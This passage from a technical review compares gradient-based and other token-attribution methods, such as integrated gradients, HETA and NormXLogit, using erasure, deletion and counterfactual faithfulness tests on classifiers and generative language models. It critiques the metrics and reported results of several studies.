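The next table gives the main numerical results. Higher is better except for the masking curve and sufficiency, where lower is better. Planted-marker figures are averages over the nine combinations of dataset and rule. The ranges for IG cover the different reference inputs, with logits as the output.

| Study and test | Gradient, norm | Gradient-times-input, signed | Gradient-times-input, norm | IG, signed |
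|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues, masking curve, BERT on e-SNLI | 38.01 | 56.98 | 37.05 | – |
| Bastings and colleagues, planted markers, BERT | 0.98 | 0.44 | – | 0.36 to 0.65 |
| Bastings and colleagues, planted markers, LSTM | 0.61 | 0.82 | – | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Zaman and Belinkov, translations | 0.566 | 0.059 | 0.720 | 0.188 |
| Zaman and Belinkov, comprehensiveness | 0.316 | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.304 |
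| Zaman and Belinkov, sufficiency | 0.264 | 0.281 | 0.248 | 0.286 |
| Mariotti and colleagues, mosaics, DistilBERT on SST-2 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | – | 0.918 |

Signed gradient-times-input does badly on every BERT-type model in the table, and normalization is a likely reason. IG's results vary more. It easily beats the gradient norm in a test that requires signs but loses to it in tests that measure only which tokens matter. Even within one test, the best method can change with the model output used to compute the attributions. When Zaman and Belinkov computed them from the loss for the correct label instead of the top class's score, signed IG's sufficiency improved from 0.286 to 0.231, the best of any method.

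How the gradient and IG compare also depends on the task. A planted marker determines the label alone or with one other token, and no other word can replace it. A film review usually contains several words that support the same label, and this redundancy can make the gradient at the input vanish while IG still assigns credit. Recursive ROAR results with RoBERTa fit this difference. The gradient led on the artificial bAbI stories, where a few sentences contain the answer, and IG led on film reviews. But with masked fine-tuning, the gradient scored above unsigned IG on IMDB, so redundancy cannot be the whole explanation.

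Planted markers also give only part of the correct ranking. They should rank first, but the test has no correct order for the other words and cannot assess how an attribution handles cues already in the data, which are common. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which also inserts artificial shortcuts into film reviews, includes a review with no inserted shortcut that ends "Rating: 4/10". One of the attribution methods it tests gave its highest score, 0.869, to the token "10". An attribution could find every planted marker and still miss a cue like this, which would matter more to a developer.

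The markers may favour the gradient norm on BERT. They are new to the vocabulary, so pretraining did not shape their embeddings. If those embeddings are shorter than those of ordinary words, normalization will enlarge their gradients regardless of what the classifier has learned about them. Bastings et al. note that existing words could serve as markers if the training data contain no counterexamples to the rule. Repeating the BERT experiment with such words would show how much of the gradient's near-perfect precision depends on the markers being new.

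## Erasure tests on generative language models

The tests with planted markers, translations and mosaics all used models that choose among a few labels. An attribution method for classifiers can also explain a single token from a generative language model by treating that token as the predicted class. Explaining a longer answer is more complicated, and so is erasing part of the prompt when the model has no mask token.

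### Measuring a response instead of a class

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the response. The model's log-probability for the whole response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The tester generates the response once, from the intact prompt. After each erasure, the tester feeds the model the altered prompt followed by the original response, and records the probability of each response token given the altered prompt and the earlier response tokens. Reusing the same response avoids having to decide whether two differently worded responses mean the same thing.

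Long responses have low probabilities simply because they multiply many numbers below 1. *Tracing the Evidence*, which tests models that read both images and text, corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$f(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Correcting for length with the geometric mean of the token probabilities makes the score less sensitive to a change in a single token when the response is long. Suppose that erasing one word of the prompt lowers the probability of one response token from 0.90 to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged. The log-probability of the response falls by 2.89, whatever its length. The geometric mean falls by 62 per cent if the response has three tokens, but by only 9 per cent if it has thirty.

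Using logarithms also changes comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because a drop in log-probability has no upper limit, whereas a drop in probability cannot exceed 1. A fall from 0.9 to 0.09 then counts as much as a fall from 0.009 to 0.0009. A few prompts on which the response becomes almost impossible can therefore dominate an average.

The attribution also has to cover the whole response. For gradient-times-input and IG, attributing the total log-probability gives the same scores as attributing each response token separately and adding the results. This is not true of the gradient score, which is the length of the gradient. If a prompt token has gradient $(1, 0)$ for one response token and $(-1, 0)$ for another, the two lengths add up to 2, but the summed gradient has length 0. Two studies could therefore both report "the gradient" for the same response and rank the prompt tokens differently.

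### One deletion test, by token and by sentence

Consider the prompt "Mia moved to Lima in May. Her brother stayed in Oslo. Where does Mia live?" and the response "In Lima." A deletion test goes as follows:

1. Generate the response from the full prompt and fix it.
2. Run the model on the prompt and response together, and record the probability of each response token.
3. Compute an attribution score for every prompt token.
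4. Erase the highest-scoring prompt token, leave the response as it is, and record the probabilities again.
5. Repeat until no prompt tokens are left, then do the same for several random orders.

For a sentence-level test, the tester adds up the scores within each sentence and erases whole sentences in order of their totals. The table shows some possible results, with invented probabilities.

| Erased from the prompt | Probabilities of "In", "Lima" and "." | Geometric mean |
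|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.88 |
| "May" | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.88 |
| "Lima" | 0.80, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.34 |
| First sentence | 0.80, 0.03, 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Second sentence | 0.80, 0.93, 0.95 | 0.89 |

The token-level test distinguishes an attribution that ranks "Lima" first from one that ranks "May" first, but the sentence-level test does not, because both words are in the first sentence. The sentence-level test needs only three erasures instead of eighteen, and what remains of the prompt is still grammatical. But a random order is also harder to beat, because three sentences have only six possible orders and a third of them start with the right sentence.

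Without a mask token, the tester has to delete tokens or replace them with something else. Deletion shifts the rest of the prompt and the response to the left. Earlier tokens are unaffected, because a decoder never uses later text to process earlier text. In models such as Llama, which encode the distances between tokens, deletion shortens only the distances that span the gap. Of the replacements that recent tests use, the end-of-sequence token is particularly doubtful, because it normally marks the end of the text.

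### Llama 2 as a classifier

One way to avoid the problem of long responses is to turn a decoder into a classifier. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) did this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and also tested BERT and DeBERTa. The Llama 2 faithfulness results therefore apply to a large decoder but not to generated text.

Their method needs no gradients. It applies the model's classification layer to the final vector of each token, takes the logit for the predicted class, and multiplies it by the length of the token's input embedding. They include this length because earlier research found that rarer, more informative words tend to have longer embeddings.

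The table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better), averaged over erasure levels in steps of 10 per cent. Abbasi and colleagues deleted tokens for Llama 2 and masked them for BERT. They used the L1 norm to reduce each vector from the three gradient methods to one number, so these methods' scores are unsigned. MNLI and QNLI are datasets of sentence pairs.

| Attribution | Llama 2: SST-2 | Llama 2: MNLI | Llama 2: QNLI | BERT: SST-2 | BERT: MNLI | BERT: QNLI |
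|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 |
| Gradient | 0.216 | 0.364 | 0.334 | 0.331 | 0.460 | 0.360 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.236 | 0.442 | 0.353 | 0.339 | 0.456 | 0.364 |
| IG | 0.220 | 0.448 | 0.336 | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.364 |
| Embedding length alone | 0.299 | 0.420 | 0.272 | 0.311 | 0.393 | 0.304 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.519 | 0.363 | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.402 |

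With BERT, all three gradient methods beat random scores on every dataset, by between 0.086 and 0.122. With Llama 2, all three did worse than random on SST-2, and the gradient also did worse on MNLI. On a fourth dataset, STS-B, the models rate how similar two sentences are, and deleting tokens according to a good attribution should lower the correlation with the correct ratings. Llama 2's correlation was 0.283 after random deletion, 0.237 after deletion by IG, and 0.351 after deletion by the gradient.

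These results suggest that findings about BERT may not carry over to decoders. The cause is unclear because the models differ in size, architecture, fine-tuning and replacement function. Repeating the BERT runs with deletion instead of masking would at least isolate the effect of the replacement function.

The row for embedding length shows a score that would fail a randomization test but can do well on erasure. Abbasi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and normally leaves the original weights unchanged, so embedding lengths would be the same for all of their Llama 2 classifiers. Yet this score beat all three gradient methods on SST-2, presumably because deleting rare words damages a short review whichever classifier is used.

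### HETA and its deletion and insertion curves

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tested decoders on text they generate. They attribute one target token at a time, with the score

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

Here $M_i$ estimates how much information flows from prompt token $i$ to the target through the attention layers. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability, using its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). $I_i$ measures how much the model's next-token distribution changes when token $i$ is masked, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, are 0.5. Since computing $I_i$ involves masking each token in turn, the method includes an erasure test, which should help it on other erasure tests.

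They justify the curvature term by arguing that gradients and IG can miss inputs that matter. Their example is $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(0, 0)$, with a reference input of $(-1, -1)$. The output is 0 all along IG's path, so the gradient and IG are zero, yet moving to $(2.1, 0)$ raises the output to 0.1. But zero correctly predicts the effect of erasure here, because replacing the input with the reference leaves the output at 0. The second derivatives at $(0, 0)$ are also zero, so the Hessian would not detect the inputs either. The example therefore does not show that curvature helps, although it can in smoother functions.

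The main deletion and insertion results are for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on LongRA. The LongRA prompts put distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". The table shows four of the six methods. MoRF is the area for deleting the most relevant tokens first, and LeRF is the area for deleting the least relevant tokens first. Attention rollout combines attention weights across layers.

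| Attribution | MoRF (higher is better) | LeRF (lower is better) | AOPC, deletion (higher is better) | AOPC, insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 40.8 | 43.2 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Attention rollout | 41.3 | 42.9 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| ReAGent | 42.6 | 41.9 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| HETA | 44.0 | 40.2 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

IG came last of the six methods on every measure, but the definitions make this hard to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues define MoRF as the area under the probability curve. A smaller area should then be better, as with other deletion curves, so IG would be the best method in the table and HETA the worst. They probably mean the area over the curve, since that would agree with their ranking by AOPC.

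On that reading, the area over the curve would be smaller when IG's highest-ranked tokens are erased first (40.8) than when its lowest-ranked tokens are (43.2). A random order would give equal areas on average, so IG would be worse than chance. But the paper also reports the gap between the two curves, where higher is better, and IG's gap is positive (0.35). The comparison doesn't include a random ordering, which could help resolve this conflict.

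Pramanik and colleagues also ran a test that leaves the text intact. They took the five highest-ranked tokens and replaced their internal contributions to the target with those from a different run of the model, a technique called activation patching. Across 2,000 examples with GPT-J, the log-probability of the correct token fell by 0.067 for gradients, 0.081 for attention rollout and 0.143 for HETA. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were nearly the same. This is more direct evidence against the gradient because patching avoids damaged text, but this test also has no random comparison. It is also puzzling that HETA's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the measured effects of patching, while a baseline ranking that itself came from interventions reached only 0.62.

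They also built 2,000 texts that join a passage from a story to a passage from a science question, much as mosaics join reviews. The score for each text is the share of the attribution that falls on the words that answer the question, minus the share that falls on the story. The shares add up to 1 and HETA's attributions are never negative, so its score cannot exceed 1. The reported scores for GPT-J are −0.34 for IG and 4.80 for HETA, so they must be on some other scale.

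### Averaging over every possible word

A prompt with a gap in it is unlike ordinary text, however the tester fills the gap. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids choosing a filler by averaging over all of them. Its score for prompt token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{v} p(y \mid x_{i \leftarrow v})\; p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $x_{i \leftarrow v}$ is the prompt with $v$ in position $i$, and $p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability that $v$ belongs there given the rest of the prompt. A decoder only predicts forwards, so it doesn't output this last probability directly. Bayes' rule supplies it. For each $v$, multiply the probability that $v$ follows the earlier prompt tokens by the probability that the later prompt tokens follow $v$, then rescale the products so that they sum to 1.

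For example, a model might give the response "Tokyo" a probability of 0.90 after the prompt "The capital of Japan is". If the rest of the prompt gives "Japan" a probability of 0.2, and "Tokyo" is practically impossible after any other country, the average probability of "Tokyo" is $0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.18$ and the score for "Japan" is $\log(0.90/0.18) = 1.61$. If an earlier sentence about Japan had raised the probability of "Japan" to 0.9, the score would be only 0.11. A token that the model can predict from its surroundings therefore gets a low score even if the response depends on it. This is a form of redundancy, and the low score is correct if the goal is to measure what the token adds to the rest of the prompt.

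The formula needs the model's output for every word in the vocabulary at every prompt position, so the experiments are small. They use only seven prompts and six models with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. The experiments compare the score with gradient-times-input, LIME, occlusion, ReAGent and gradient SHAP, a method related to IG that averages gradients between a reference and the input.

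The paper evaluates each method on infidelity, normalized AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, replacing tokens rather than deleting them. The new score did better than the others or came close to them in most cases. The charts show results for each model but include no averages and no random ordering, so they do not establish whether gradient-times-input beats chance. The paper describes normalized AOPC only as the average drop over deletion steps and does not mention the rescaling that Edin and colleagues introduced, without which scores for the six models would not be comparable.

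The prompts also show why whole responses are difficult to explain. One prompt contained a short passage about the Cassini space probe and a question about when it was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated the answer 1997, but put it in stray quotation marks and added comments on the grammar of the sentence. An attribution for the whole response has to explain the punctuation and the grammar comments as well as the date. When the researchers changed the label "Passage" in the prompt to "Sentence", the response became more coherent. Labels such as "Question" often received high scores, which makes sense if they determine the form of the response. A tester who wants to know where the date came from should attribute and measure only the date's tokens.

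### Reasoning between the prompt and the answer

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which can make an erasure test misleading. Suppose the response is "Mia moved to Lima, so she lives in Lima", and the tester measures only the last word. Erasing "Lima" from the prompt will have little effect, because the model can copy the word from earlier in the fixed response. The prompt then looks unimportant, although the model would not have written the reasoning without it. *Tracing the Evidence* measures the probability of the complete response, which captures the drop in probability of the first "Lima" but dilutes it over all the other tokens.

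Attributions have the same problem. The usual approach computes scores for each generated token, discards the scores that fall on earlier generated tokens and adds up the rest. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* instead passes the credit of generated text back to the prompt. It proceeds in three steps:

1. For each generated token or sentence, compute attribution scores for everything that came before it, including earlier parts of the response.
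2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the others so that they sum to 1.
3. Add up the influence along every path from the answer back to the prompt, multiplying the scores along each path.

If the matrix $A$ holds the rescaled scores, with one row for each piece of text and zeros in the rows of the prompt, the total influence is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms, because text can only be influenced by earlier text.

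For example, suppose the prompt has two sentences, P1 and P2, and the model writes a reasoning sentence R and then an answer. R depends on P1 and P2 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the answer depends on P1, P2 and R with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The usual approach keeps only the answer's direct weights on P1 and P2, 0.1 and 0.2, so it ranks P2 first. The graph also includes their influence through R, which gives P1 $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.73$ and P2 $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.27$, so P1 ranks first.

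The paper tested the idea on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using three datasets that require several steps of retrieval or reasoning. To save computation, it attributed sentences rather than tokens. Adding the graph improved existing attribution methods by up to 134 per cent, and by up to 40 per cent on average.

Each gain is measured against the same method without the graph. The gains therefore support the claim that intermediate text matters, but they don't show how gradient methods compare with one another or with random orders. A percentage gain can also look large because the starting score was close to zero. Setting negative scores to zero is a drawback for gradient-times-input and IG in particular, since it discards their evidence against a token. The paper accepts this loss because negative values would change sign from step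 to step and cancel out along the paths.

### Fluent replacements instead of gaps

Another way to keep the prompt natural is to replace an important word with another that fits the context, so that "Mia moved to Lima" becomes "Mia moved to Quito". In 2024, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh proposed a test of attributions for autoregressive models that uses such generated counterfactuals. If the attribution is faithful, changing the words it ranks highest should change the prediction more than changing other words does.

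A counterfactual test compares one word with another, whereas deletion compares a word's presence with its absence. As with mask tokens, gradient-times-input is a poor match for this test because it compares the word with zero. IG can use the changed prompt as its reference input if both prompts have the same number of tokens, and every unchanged word then gets a score of zero. Switching tests could therefore change the ranking of the gradient methods merely because one of them has a better-matched reference.

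*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* includes an experiment of this type that also lets the response vary. It replaced each prompt token with the model's most likely candidates for that position, generated a new response each time, and counted how often the original response came back word for word. Replacing tokens with scores near zero reproduced the original response more often, while replacing tokens with large positive or negative scores produced more varied responses, even when there were few candidates. This supports the paper's own score, but the experiment did not include gradient methods. Exact matching also counts a harmless rewording as a complete change.

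Pramanik and colleagues combined the two approaches. They replaced the words that contain the answer with a plausible alternative, such as a different unit, and then deleted tokens in the order given by each attribution. Averaged over four models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, the AOPC was 0.32 for IG, 0.24 for attention rollout, 0.44 for ReAGent and 0.63 for HETA. IG therefore scored higher than attention rollout, although it had scored slightly lower in the ordinary deletion test on GPT-J. The two tests also used different models and datasets, so the replacement may not be the cause of the changed order. IG was the only gradient method in both tests, so they don't show whether fluent replacements would reorder the gradient score, gradient-times-input and IG.

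### Results that depend on who runs the test

These studies differ in almost every choice that affects an erasure score.

| Study | Output measured | Treatment of erased tokens | Gradient methods | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues | Class probability, Llama 2 | Deleted | Gradient, gradient-times-input, IG | Yes |
| Pramanik and colleagues, deletion curves | Probability of one next token, GPT-J | Deleted | IG | No |
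| *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* | Log-probability of a fixed response, six small models | Replaced | Gradient-times-input, gradient SHAP | No |
| *Tracing the Evidence* | Geometric mean over a fixed response, Qwen3-VL-8B | Replaced by padding | None | No |

Averaging the four studies' results would be meaningless because drops in class probability and log-probability have different units, and only one of the studies includes a random order for comparison across studies. Huang and Chan's deletion and insertion tests on Llama and Mistral also included a random order, which all three gradient methods beat on average, in contrast to the result for Llama 2 on SST-2.

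All four studies also propose a method of their own, and the ranking of the other methods can change from one paper to the next. Zhao and Shan, who introduced ReAGent, reported an average Soft-NC of 3.92 for it on GPT-J, against 2.94 for IG. Pramanik and colleagues used the same model, the same three kinds of prompt and the same metric, but their results average 1.45 for ReAGent, 1.60 for IG and 7.8 for HETA.

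HETA ranked first in its developers' tests but last in another team's. *Tracing the Evidence* compared eight methods by deleting and inserting image patches on MMStar, a set of questions about images, and HETA had the worst score on both measures. Its deletion score was 0.463, where lower is better, compared with 0.458 for ReAGent, 0.439 for attention rollout and 0.352 for the paper's own method. When the test also included the words of the question, HETA beat ReAGent and attention rollout on deletion but trailed the other five methods. Pramanik and colleagues designed HETA for text, so its poor results on images do not refute theirs. But the reversal is a reason to give little weight to a baseline's score in a paper that proposes a competing method, such as IG's last place on GPT-J.
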